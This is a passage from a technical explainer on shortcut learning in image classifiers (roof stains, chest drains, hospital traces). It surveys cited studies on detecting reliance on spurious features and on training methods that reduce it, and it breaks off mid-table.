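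The training recipe can matter as much as the design. Many researchers have believed that convolutional networks inherently favor texture over shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) found that one such network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed texture away, but only 28% when they cut the pictures into small squares and rearranged them. The same design with a modern training recipe kept 62%, and people kept 76%. The team also found that medical models relied more on color, and models for aerial and satellite images more on texture, so a result from everyday photographs may not hold for images of roofs or skin.

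The findings on learning rate, the size of each training step, seem to contradict each other. Suhail and colleagues found that large steps increased reliance on the white squares. In an earlier paper with the same title, Suhail and Sethi (2025) also found that longer training increased this reliance. But in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that large steps reduced reliance on proxies in many datasets, including Waterbirds and photographs of celebrities' faces.

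The likely explanation is that the white squares had no exceptions. Barsbey and colleagues argue that large steps quickly make a network overconfident, so it gets the exceptions badly wrong, and these mistakes then dominate training. In the roof example, if a model uses only the proxy and its outputs have a size of 1, the 5% of exceptions account for 13% of the total error. At a size of 4, they account for 74%. When the proxy always matches the label, there are no such mistakes to learn from. Large steps even helped on a version of the star and moon pictures where position was misleading in 10% of the training examples.

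### More pictures from the same source

Collecting more data may not fix this problem. The gradients in the roof example are averages, so a million roofs from the same region would give the same 0.25 and 0.9 as a thousand, and the proxy would still start with the larger gradient.

A larger collection does contain more exceptions, and a model has more trouble memorizing 5,000 of them than 50. Whether that is enough depends on how much better the true feature predicts the labels. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels:

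total length = length of the rule + (number of pictures × cost of errors per picture)

A simple rule gives the shortest description until correcting its errors takes more bits than its simplicity saves. Suppose the stain rule takes 100 bits to describe and a rule that recognizes loose shingles perfectly takes 5,000. If stains match the label 95% of the time, correcting the stain rule takes about 0.29 bits per picture, so the shingle rule gives the shorter description after about 17,000 pictures. If stains match 99% of the time, it does so after about 61,000. If they always match in that region, the stain rule gives the shorter description however many pictures the developer collects there.

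Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with artificial colors and watermarks. The amount of data at which networks switched from one feature to another closely matched the theory's predictions (correlation 0.976). But more data sometimes made the networks less reliable. When the digit's shape predicted the label imperfectly, networks with enough examples switched from shape to watermarks that were specific to each source and harder to learn. A larger archive from the same few hospitals could likewise lead a network to learn the subtler traces of each scanner.

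## How can testers find out which features a model uses?

A model can contain information without using it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, notes that such information may be left over from earlier processing and never affect the output. A model uses a feature only if changing that feature, and nothing else, would change its answer. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, call this reliance. In their example, a model that screens résumés may register an applicant's gender, but it should give the same score to an otherwise identical applicant of another gender.

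### Comparing errors between groups

External tests and subgroup scores are the easiest methods to use because they need only the model's answers and correct labels, but they show where a model fails, not why. A common summary of subgroup scores is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst.

In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) set up a case where the cause was known. They trained three networks to detect pneumothorax on chest X-rays, varying the share of pneumothorax patients in the training data who had a chest drain. They tested each network on X-rays with the same mix as its training set and on a balanced set where drains gave no clue to the diagnosis.

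| Pneumothorax patients with a drain, in training | AUC, same mix | AUC, balanced test | Average change in predicted probability after editing the drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 |

The drop from 0.98 to 0.65 is expected, because the researchers had planted a shortcut. In ordinary data, the groups being compared usually differ in other ways too. As Weng and colleagues point out, if patients with pacemakers also tend to have text markers on their X-rays, testers can't tell from scores which of the two a network uses. The original chest drain finding has the same weakness.

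### Removing part of the picture

Testers can also cover the part of the image that should matter and see whether the model still succeeds. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) did this with 93,203 chest X-rays. Networks trained and tested with a black rectangle over the lungs still had an AUC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model that received only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.72 and 0.60, so the uncovered part of the image held useful information beyond those three facts.

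Like the eight-pixel test on PlantVillage, this shows what a network could use. To learn what an ordinary network does use, the team also trained networks on complete X-rays and then covered parts of the test images. For all five conditions they studied, these networks did better on images with the lungs covered than on images showing only the lungs.

However, the masking itself can make these results misleading. A mask that follows the edge of the lungs reveals their shape, which is why the team also used rectangles. A tight mask also leaves legitimate evidence outside it, because fluid collects around the lungs and an enlarged heart lies between them. Performance rose a lot when the visible area was expanded from the lungs alone to a rectangle that included nearby tissue. A network may also fail simply because its training images had no large black areas.

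Sometimes this method reveals no problem. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested on eye photographs without the disc had an AUC of 0.58, or 0.44 when a rectangle hid the disc's outline, compared with 0.78 for networks that received only the disc.

### Editing a single feature

Counterfactual images come closest to the definition of use, because the tester changes one feature and keeps the rest. Researchers could swap the markers on COVID-19 X-rays by cutting and pasting, but a drain crosses the lung and is harder to remove. Weng and colleagues used a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to alter a small area of each X-ray until a separate classifier no longer detected a drain (or detected one, if there had been none). The last column of the table above shows that the stronger the link in training, the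 more the edit changed the network's answer. The method needs no diagnosis for the test images, because it only compares two answers from the same network.

In the most biased network, painting in a drain raised the predicted probability of pneumothorax by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04, a difference the averages don't show. Perhaps the removal left traces, or the network also used other features that tend to appear with drains. Either way, a tester who had only removed drains would have concluded that the network hardly used them.

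Editing images can reveal a shortcut that ordinary scores miss. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained ten networks to detect fluid around the lungs, using data with an increasingly strong link between the fluid and the direction of the X-ray. Patients too ill to stand usually have their X-rays taken lying down, from front to back. When the team edited images to change the apparent direction, the diagnosis changed in 11% of images for the network trained without a link and in 47% for the one trained with the strongest link. The ordinary score, AUC on unedited images, stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten networks.

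A network with no reason to use the direction still changed its answer on 11% of the images, probably in part because the edit altered more than the direction. In a separate check of the team's image generator, a classifier recovered the original fluid label from only 73% of the images after such an edit, though some of the errors may be the classifier's own. Testers should therefore compare a model's result, such as the 47% here, with a baseline like the 11%, not with zero.

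The generator may have learned the same spurious correlation as the model under test. If nearly every drain in its training images came with a collapsed lung, it may re-inflate the lung as it removes the drain. Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by training the classifier that guides the edit only on images of diseased patients. An edit that removes too little can also mislead testers. *PRISM* (2025) describes a classifier that kept predicting that medical devices were present after the researchers had edited them out. It had probably learned to infer devices from fluid around the lungs, but leftover traces of a device could produce the same result.

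### Saliency maps and unknown shortcuts

A tester can edit only a feature that somebody already suspects. A saliency map might expose a shortcut nobody had thought of by showing a bright patch in an unexpected place. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs.

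Testers planted a shortcut by adding a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. To confirm that a network used the shortcut, they added the same signal to pictures from other classes and counted how often the network's answer switched to that class. They called a network faulty if more than 85% of the answers switched and normal if fewer than 10% did.

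The maps could reveal that a network relied on the tag if testers knew to check the tag. On tagged hand X-rays, the faulty network's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. But the normal network's maps scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same ideal, so they often highlighted a tag that the network wasn't using. None of the four mapping methods reliably revealed the blur.

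The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Among people who had no warning about the shortcut, the faulty network's median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with saliency maps, which was still not low enough to reject it. The median with maps was also 3 among people who had been told what shortcuts to expect. Only one method, which measures how much a network depends on a concept that the tester names in advance, lowered the median to 2, and only among people who had been warned.

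*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all. But even a faithful map shows only which part of a roof photo the model used. If a stain and a lifted shingle are in the same place, testers can't tell from the map which one the model relied on.

### Sorting thousands of maps

Nobody can inspect every map in a large collection, and a shortcut may affect only some of the pictures. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used a program to group similar maps so that a person could review a few groups instead. The sugar beet researchers used the same idea to find that their network relied on agar.

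Lapuschkin's team applied it to a classifier trained on a well-known set of 9,963 photographs. The maps for horses fell into four groups. One marked the horse and rider, another marked hurdles and other riding equipment, and two marked a source tag in the corner, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which had gone unnoticed. To test the tag's effect, the team cut it out, which greatly weakened the horse prediction, and pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, which changed the answer from car to horse.

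Grouping the maps also revealed a feature that the researchers had missed when they looked through a newer network's maps by hand. That network needed square inputs, so the software padded the edges of each picture. For airplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's answers.

Saliency maps are probably most useful in this way, for finding features to check with an editing test. The method works when a shortcut has its own place in the picture and appears in many pictures but not all. A color cast over every leaf, or a shortcut that always overlaps the true feature, would not form a separate group. A person also still has to recognize what each group has in common.

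### Probes, and changing what a network encodes

Probes measure what information a network's internal activity contains, so a high score is weak evidence that the network uses that information. Achara and colleagues trained one network to detect fluid around the lungs on X-rays where the patient's sex almost perfectly predicted the diagnosis, and another on data where sex did not predict it. A probe could identify sex from both, with an AUC of 0.924 for the biased network and 0.909 for the balanced one.

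Probes can also rely on shortcuts. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), a probe had to report the color of one specific circle in a diagram, using the model's internal activity for a single patch of the picture. On some patches it reached 100% accuracy by reporting whatever color was there, without identifying the right circle. The researchers fixed this by adding diagrams without that circle, for which the correct answer was "not applicable".

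A low score doesn't prove that the information is gone, either. Fel and colleagues applied a standard erasure method to remove the background from the middle layers of a bird classifier. A simple probe retrained there had an AUC of 0.59, close to guessing, but a more flexible probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, simple probes could detect the background again.

*Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to test whether a network uses a feature it encodes. The researchers gave a diagnostic network a second task, predicting the patient's age. Training rewarded internal activity that revealed age in some runs and penalized it in others. The team trained 125 networks over 25 settings, then measured how well each one encoded age and how much its error rates varied with the patient's age. If the networks'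 errors come from using age, the two measurements should rise and fall together.

For fluid around the lungs, networks that encoded age more strongly also tended to have error rates that varied more with age. The correlation was weak (0.22) in the original data, where patients with fluid were about three years older on average. It was strong (0.67) when the researchers selected patients to widen the gap to 11 years, and it disappeared when they balanced the ages. Even networks that encoded age about equally well could have error rates that varied by very different amounts, from about 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data to 47% after training on biased data.

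Making an acne classifier encode age more or less strongly had no clear effect on how much its error rates differed by age. The classifier had looked like an obvious case of the same problem, because acne patients were 18.6 years younger than the others, the network encoded age well, and its error rates varied by up to 53% per decade. Brown and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the disparity was something else, perhaps that acne looks different in older patients or that the labels are less accurate for them. The evidence that the acne and X-ray results differ is weaker than it sounds, because the correlation between age encoding and the disparity was 0.18 for acne, just short of statistical significance, and 0.22 in the original X-ray data, just past it.

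The test requires training many networks and knowing each patient's age. It detects whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does.

### OSCAR: comparing maps from three networks

OSCAR, which Achara and colleagues released in December 2025, turns saliency maps into a statistical test and locates the shortcut in the image. Suppose a tester suspects that a network for detecting fluid around the lungs uses the patient's sex. OSCAR compares that network with a reference network, trained for the same task on data where sex doesn't help predict fluid, and a sex network, trained to predict sex.

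The tester makes a saliency map for every test image with each network, divides the maps into small squares, and ranks the squares in each map by importance. A square's median rank across all images shows how important it generally is to that network. The tester then computes a partial correlation by calculating how far the suspect network's ranks differ from those predicted by the reference network's ranks, doing the same for the sex network, and correlating the two sets of differences.

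In an invented example, a square at the base of the lung ranks 3rd for the suspect network, 5th for the sex network and 4th for the reference. This square adds little to the correlation because the reference already accounts for its importance. A square over the breast ranks 10th for the suspect and sex networks but 150th for the reference, so it adds a lot. Coloring each square by its contribution gives a map of the likely shortcut.

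In the X-ray experiment, nearly all the women in the training data had fluid and nearly all the men did not, with only 25 exceptions of each kind among 10,000 images. The partial correlation was 0.91 for one network design and 0.79 for another, and it fell toward zero as the researchers raised the share of exceptions to 40%. They ran the same test on a network that classified hair color in photographs of faces, where hair color was a nearly perfect predictor of gender. The map highlighted the lower part of the face, not the hair. In the X-rays, the contributions were spread widely, perhaps because breast tissue casts a broad shadow.

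Similar maps don't prove that a model uses a feature, so the team also reduced the weight of the suspicious regions inside the network and increased the weight of the others. For one face network, this raised worst-group accuracy from 21% to 75%, while shuffled versions of the map left it at 21% on average, so the location of the regions mattered. On X-rays, the same step raised worst-group accuracy from 26% to 30% for one network design and lowered it from 35% to 33% for the other. The researchers tuned the strength of the correction on part of the balanced test data, and a developer might not have such data.

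OSCAR's main advantage is that testers don't have to know what the shortcut looks like, which helps when people can't see it. They still have to suspect that the model uses sex as a shortcut, know each patient's sex, and have enough exceptions to train the reference network. Two networks can also rely on the same region for different reasons. The images also have to line up, as chest X-rays roughly do. In aerial photographs, the same square might show a chimney in one image and a lawn in the next.

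### Asking a language model which features look wrong

A network's internal activity is a long list of numbers, and each number usually reflects several features. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild this list from a much larger set of features, only a few of which may be active at a time. This limit tends to make each feature easier to interpret. In November 2026, Fel and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire combined a sparse autoencoder with a language model to search for shortcuts without specifying them in advance.

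They returned to chest drains. Their training set had 1,152 X-rays, half from patients with both a pneumothorax and a drain and half from patients with neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly. They used an existing X-ray network, without changing it, to convert each image into 768 numbers, and trained a simple classifier to diagnose pneumothorax from those numbers. The sparse autoencoder split the network's output into 12,288 features, and they kept the 120 that best separated the two groups of patients.

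For each of these features, Claude Opus 5.5 received the five X-rays that activated it most, with the active areas marked, and scored the feature from 0 to 10. One set of instructions explained that every pneumothorax patient had a drain and asked about tubes and lines. With these instructions, 24 features scored at least 8. Another set never mentioned drains and asked only whether the feature marked something that wasn't evidence of pneumothorax. This set identified 38 features, including 18 of the 24. The 38 features marked drains crossing the lung, but also heart monitor leads, text printed on the image, and black borders.

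So the general instructions were enough to find the drain without a hint, along with other features the classifier might have used. The list doesn't show that the classifier used any of them, though, because the features describe the output of the X-ray network, which was the same whatever the classifier learned to do with it.

The training step provides better evidence. The researchers ranked 600 X-rays by how strongly the suspicious features were active, then compared high- and low-ranking images with the same diagnosis. This gave them up to eight directions, meaning combinations of the 768 numbers that changed along with the suspicious features. They then retrained the classifier with a penalty for changing its answer along those directions. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training, 56.0% with training on balanced data, and at least 56.0% with several versions of the penalty.

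That is a real improvement, since 33.3% on a yes-or-no question means the classifier was wrong about most patients in at least one group. But 56% is barely better than chance. Each group in the test also had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points, and small differences between methods mean little.

The procedure was also less automatic than it sounds. A language model named the shortcut, but the researchers still needed drain labels to choose the settings and to select the 600 X-rays. Those X-rays contained equal numbers of all four combinations of pneumothorax and drain. A hospital whose pneumothorax patients all had drains could not have assembled that set, because it would have had no X-rays of a pneumothorax without a drain.

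### Testing a roof model in four cells

A simple test for a suspected shortcut, such as roof stains, can give a buyer most of the information they need. The tester collects roofs of four kinds: failing and stained, failing and clean, sound and stained, and sound and clean. To sort them, someone presses on the shingles, as the Florida researchers did, and the tester sets in advance what share of loose strips counts as failing. The model then classifies each roof from a photograph taken at about the same time. Here are invented results for two models on 100 roofs of each kind.

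| Share judged correctly | Failing, stained | Failing, clean | Sound, stained | Sound, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 55% | 50% | 94% |
| Model B | 80% | 76% | 78% | 82% |

Model A does well when the stain matches the roof's condition and badly when it doesn't. In the home region described at the start, where most sound roofs are clean, it would look like the better product, with 89% accuracy against 81% for Model B. In the humid region, it would score 71% and Model B 80%. Testers could detect this weakness without testing in the humid region by comparing worst-group accuracy, which is 50% for Model A and 76% for Model B.

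With 100 roofs in a cell, a score of 50% is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and with 25 roofs by about 20. The cells should also be as alike as possible in roof age, shade and image quality. Shingle color needs particular care because algae hardly shows on dark shingles, so the clean roofs could include more dark ones. Lifted edges may be harder to see on dark roofs, and Model A's 55% might then be due to shingle color rather than stains.

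Editing the stain out of the photographs helps settle this, because the roof itself stays the same. Suppose Model A calls 50 of the sound, stained roofs failing, and 42 of those answers change to "sound" when the stain is removed. As a control, the tester uses the same software to repaint an equally large area of each roof without removing the stain, and 3 answers change. The stain then probably accounts for about 39 of the 50 errors. The tester should also add stains to photographs of clean roofs, since the chest drain experiment showed that adding and removing a feature can give very different results. Comparing photographs taken before and after a roof is gently washed would avoid the need for editing software, provided the light was similar.

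Low scores in the failing cells need to be compared with experienced inspectors' results on the same photographs, since loose shingles can lie flat. If the inspectors miss the same clean roofs as the models, the photographs probably don't show the damage.

These scores depend on labels from someone who has touched the shingles. A labeler working only from the same photographs might mark 80 of the 100 sound, stained roofs as failing. Those 80 would move to the "failing, stained" column, where the test counts Model A as right each time it calls one failing. The remaining 20 probably have the faintest stains, so Model A may get most of them right as well. Its worst score would then be the 55% on failing, clean roofs, up from 50% with no change to the model. Model B's worst score would fall from 76% to 57% or lower, because it would be marked wrong for correctly calling stained roofs sound. If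 the labeler marked every stained roof as failing and every clean one as sound, the two middle columns would be empty. Editing the photographs would still show that the stain changes Model A's answers, because that test needs no labels, but the photographs couldn't establish which answer was right.

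## Which training methods reduce reliance on proxies?

Several training methods can make a model rely less on a known proxy, and some greatly raise its accuracy on cases where the proxy misleads. Most require information that ordinary training doesn't, such as a record of which roofs have stains, an outline of the relevant part of each image, or a small set of images in which the proxy never appears.

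### Scoring each group separately

Researchers often compare these methods by worst-group accuracy, which is a model's lowest accuracy on any group when examples are grouped by condition and proxy. The table compares the stain rule with an imaginary model that relies on the shingles, using the 1,000 invented roofs in the home region. Shingles are hard to make out from above, so this model classifies only 80% of the roofs in each group correctly.

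| Group | Roofs | Stain rule | Shingle model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing, stained | 160 | 100% | 80% |
| Failing, clean | 40 | 0% | 80% |
| Sound, stained | 80 | 0% | 80% |
| Sound, clean | 720 | 100% | 80% |
| All roofs | 1,000 | 88% | 80% |

The stain rule has the higher overall accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy is 0%. In the humid region, where the stain rule scored 48% overall, the shingle model would still score 80%.

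The result depends on how testers define the groups. If nobody had recorded stains, the only groups would be failing and sound roofs. The stain rule would score 80% on the failing roofs and 90% on the sound ones, so its worst-group accuracy would equal the shingle model's.

### Changing the training pictures

The most direct remedy is to break the link between proxy and condition in the training data. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) measured how much this helps on Waterbirds by varying the share of birds on the "wrong" background while keeping the training set the same size.

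| Share on the wrong background, in training | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34% | 22% | 94% |
| 5% | 78% | 46% | 91% |
| 25% | 95% | 74% | 90% |
| 50% | 98% | 84% | 83% |

Even 5% of exceptions more than doubled accuracy on both kinds of mismatched picture. But balancing the data completely lowered accuracy on waterbirds over water from 94% to 83%, presumably because the background no longer helped.

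A developer who can't collect more exceptions can repeat the ones already in the data. Matching the 720 clean, sound roofs would require including each clean but failing roof 18 times and each stained but sound roof 9 times. The repeats add no new roofs, and a large network may memorize them. Alternatively, the developer can discard roofs until every group has 40, which leaves 160 of the original 1,000.

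Developers who control how images are collected can do better by randomizing the photographic conditions. PlantVillage's technicians could have photographed leaves from all the trials in random order and chosen the paper by coin toss. That would have broken the links between disease and light, camera and paper, as well as any links nobody had thought of. The method doesn't work for proxies such as roof stains and patients' chest drains, which developers can't assign at random.

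Training on images of the same object taken under different conditions also reduces reliance on proxies. Phuntsho and colleagues describe ScanGen, which trains pathology models on the same tissue scanned by different machines. Since the tissue is the same, differences between the paired images come from the scanning. ScanGen raised the AUC for predicting a cancer mutation from 0.738 to 0.768 and lowered a measure of how much predictions varied between scanners from 0.389 to 0.121.

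When a second photograph is impractical, developers can edit the first. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested this on ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. When they put a similar watermark on all the test pictures, a standard network's accuracy fell by 25 points. Training on pictures with randomly added watermarks reduced the drop to 6 points. Replacing backgrounds in the training pictures helped much less, reducing the accuracy lost to misleading backgrounds from 5.2 points to 4.7. The team retrained only the network's last layer, so the edited pictures could not change the earlier layers.

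### Changing the objective

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all the examples. Written by group, this is

average loss = sum over groups of (group's share of the examples × group's average loss)

Small groups barely affect the average loss. Suppose both roof models always give 90% probability to the class they choose. The logistic loss is then 0.105 for a correct answer and 2.303 for a wrong one. The average loss is 0.37 for the stain rule and 0.54 for the shingle model, so ordinary training favors the stain rule.

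Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, replaces the average with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

Group DRO loss = maximum over groups of (group's average loss)

The highest group loss is 2.30 for the stain rule and 0.54 for the shingle model, so training now favors the shingle model. Sagawa and colleagues, who published the method in 2019, implemented it by giving each group a weight. After each step, the program multiplies a group's weight by e^(step size × group's loss) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the four roof groups start with equal weights and the step size is 0.5 (far larger than usual), one update under the stain rule raises the combined weight of the two mismatched groups, which make up only 12% of the roofs, from 50% to 75%.

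Group DRO needs a proxy label for every training picture and some examples in every group. It also works poorly once a network has memorized its training set, because every group's loss is then close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues found that they had to keep the network from fitting the training set too closely, for instance by penalizing large weights or stopping training early.

### Retraining the last layer

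A network's last layer combines the features from the earlier layers into a score for each class. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed in 2022 to retrain only this layer, using data with equal numbers of examples from every group. They assumed that the network has already learned the true feature but gives it too little weight. The method takes little compute and needs proxy labels only for the balanced set.

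Le and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds and on skin images in which a colored patch appears beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. For the test, they also pasted patches into images of malignant lesions.

| Network and images | Worst-group accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, skin | 37% | 71% |
| Convolutional, birds | 46% | 82% |
| Transformer, skin | 16% | 76% |
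| Transformer, birds | 66% | 86% |

For the convolutional network, overall accuracy fell from 85% to 79% on skin images and rose from 83% to 87% on birds.

Le and colleagues also checked whether the network still encoded the proxy after retraining. For each feature that feeds the last layer, they used saliency maps to measure how much of the highlighted area lay on the patch or background. In the convolutional network, the average share barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.39 for skin and from 0.45 to 0.42 for birds. They conclude that retraining recombines the features without removing the spurious ones.

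The network may still rely on the patch less than before, since the average ignores how strongly each feature affects the answer. Pruning nearly half of the skin network's connections did reduce the share, to 0.18, but worst-group accuracy was 73%, only two points higher than with last-layer retraining. The leftover information about the patch is still a risk if someone later retrains the last layer on biased data.

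### Penalizing the wrong part of the picture

If people can mark which part of an image is irrelevant, training can penalize the model for responding to it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced this approach in 2017, with a loss of the form

loss = prediction loss + λ × sum over pixels of (mask × gradient)²

The mask is 1 where a person has marked a pixel irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. The gradient measures how much the model's output changes when the pixel changes slightly. In the original version, the output is the sum of the log probabilities of all the classes. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the gradient is 0.4 at a lawn pixel and 0.5 at a shingle pixel, the lawn pixel adds 0.16λ to the loss and the shingle pixel adds nothing.

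The sugar beet researchers used a penalty of this kind to reduce their network's reliance on the agar. Like the grouping of saliency maps, the penalty suits only proxies that occupy a separate part of the image. The gradient also measures only the effect of small changes, so a model with a small gradient on the lawn might still respond if the whole lawn turned brown.

### Separating the disease from the confounder

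Other methods change the network's internal activity, called its representation of the image. The aim is to keep information about the disease in one part of the representation and information about a misleading trait, such as the patient's sex, in another. The diagnosis then uses only the first part.

Müller and Berens compared several ways of doing this in their February 2026 benchmark. They used three sets of images:

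- handwritten digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9 and the misleading trait was line thickness
- chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the trait was sex
- eye scans, where the task was to detect drusen (deposits under the retina) and the trait was an artificial filter that removes a narrow band of detail

In training, the trait matched the label in 95% of the images. In the hardest test, 95% of the images had the combinations that were rare in training, so a model that relied on the trait would do worse than chance.

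*Adversarial training* adds a classifier that predicts the trait from the representation, and trains the network to make that classifier fail. The other methods split the representation in two and penalize a measure of dependence between the halves. Distance correlation, for example, measures whether patients who are far apart in one half also tend to be far apart in the other. *Rebalancing* repeats the rare combinations. The benchmark also tested it, alone and with each of the other methods.

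| Method | Digits, AUC | X-rays, AUC | Eye scans, AUC | Training time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1 / 6 / 5 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 1 / 2 / 6 |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 10 / 19 / 11 |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 3 / 8 / 12 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 6 / 14 / 11 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3 / 3 / 10 |
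| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 501 / 52 / 76 |
| Mutual information + rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 103 / 23 / 63 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 11 / 5 / 9 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy + rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 1 / 1 / 7 |

Mutual information and distance correlation with rebalancing did best, though mutual information was much slower because it trains an additional network to estimate the dependence. Rebalancing alone came within 0.01 of the best result on digits and X-rays. The more elaborate methods had a sizable advantage only on the eye scans, where rebalancing's score varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 0.09).

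Rebalancing alone left more of the trait in the disease half than rebalancing with distance correlation did. On X-rays, a simple classifier could identify sex from that half with 67% accuracy after rebalancing alone, 54% after rebalancing with distance correlation, and 85% after ordinary training. The X-ray AUCs were still nearly equal.

Distance correlation probably needs rebalanced training data, which keep the penalty from also discouraging correct diagnoses. If sex matches the diagnosis in 95% of patients, accurate information about the diagnosis necessarily correlates with sex, so the model is penalized for learning it.

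Maximum mean discrepancy may have done poorly simply because the benchmark's formula tests whether the two halves have the same distribution, not whether they are independent. Two identical halves would satisfy it. On digits with rebalancing, the half meant for the digit predicted line thickness with 98% accuracy.

The methods also help less when the trait is more weakly linked to the label. On digits, none helped much until the trait matched the label in more than 85% of the training images, though on X-rays several already helped at 70–85%.

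### More than one confounder

*MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) extended the mutual information method to several traits. In the main experiment, a network was trained to tell people under 51 from people over 57 by brain MRI. In the training data, both the person's sex and the study that supplied the scan matched the age group 90% of the time.

| Method | Same links as in training | Links reversed | No links |
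|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.3% | 27.2% | 70.2% |
| Rebalancing | 91.8% | 81.9% | 87.3% |
| MIMM-X | 84.2% | 82.8% | 82.6% |

MIMM-X had the steadiest accuracy, losing only 1.4 points when the links reversed. Rebalancing lost 10 points but still finished within one point of MIMM-X on the reversed test, and it scored nearly five points higher when there were no links. On chest X-rays with two planted links, both methods scored about 70% on the reversed test and about 76% on the test without links.

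Fay and colleagues point out that rebalancing more than tripled the size of the training set, which took more computing. MIMM-X depends on a scheme that adjusts the weight of each task during training. Without that scheme, accuracy on the reversed brain scans was 54% in one version and 33% in another. The developer also has to name the traits in advance.

### Removing the hospital from tissue slides

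*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tests whether the hospital traces in pathology models affect predictions for whole slides. Most combinations of models became much less accurate as the researchers strengthened the link between hospital and label in training. Two models, CONCH and KEEP, lost little accuracy on breast cancer slides.

Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, removed hospital information without retraining the large model. Zhang used adversarial training to teach a small network to convert the model's features into new ones that help one classifier identify the cancer but make another fail to identify the hospital. The study used 4,029 image patches of two breast cancer types from four hospitals.

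| Pathology model | Hospital AUC, before → after | Cancer type AUC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| UNI | 0.95 → 0.58 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| Virchow | 0.91 → 0.49 | 0.98 → 0.97 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.99 → 0.76 | 0.95 → 0.94 |

The cancer scores hardly changed, so the procedure kept most of the useful information. It may not have removed the hospital information, because a more flexible classifier might still find it, as with the bird backgrounds. Zhang also chose slides with balanced cancer types and hospitals, so the hospital already had little value as a shortcut. The result wasn't tested on an unseen hospital.

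A study of stomach slides suggests that removing more hospital information isn't always worthwhile. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) describes a simple correction that subtracts each hospital's average features from its slides. This lowered a hospital classifier's accuracy from 91% to 71%, where always naming the largest hospital would score 52%. More aggressive corrections lowered it below 60%, but their diagnostic scores were slightly worse (0.814 and 0.825, compared with 0.827).

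### Learning from a clean teacher

A developer who cannot label the proxy in every picture may still be able to collect a few hundred pictures without it. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, used such pictures to train a "specialist teacher" network. A student network then learned from the larger, biased collection while matching the teacher's predictions. Small classifiers attached to both networks let the student match the teacher at several depths as well as in its final answer.

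The team added shortcuts to chest X-rays and skin images, either faint noise over the whole image or a small square. The teacher trained on 20% of the data, without the shortcut, and the student trained on the rest. In training, the shortcut matched the label 95% of the time. The table shows the difference between the share of disease cases a network found when the shortcut indicated the right answer and the share it found when the shortcut indicated the wrong one.

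| Method | X-rays, noise | X-rays, moving square | Skin, noise | Skin, moving square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Group DRO | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| CutMix | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
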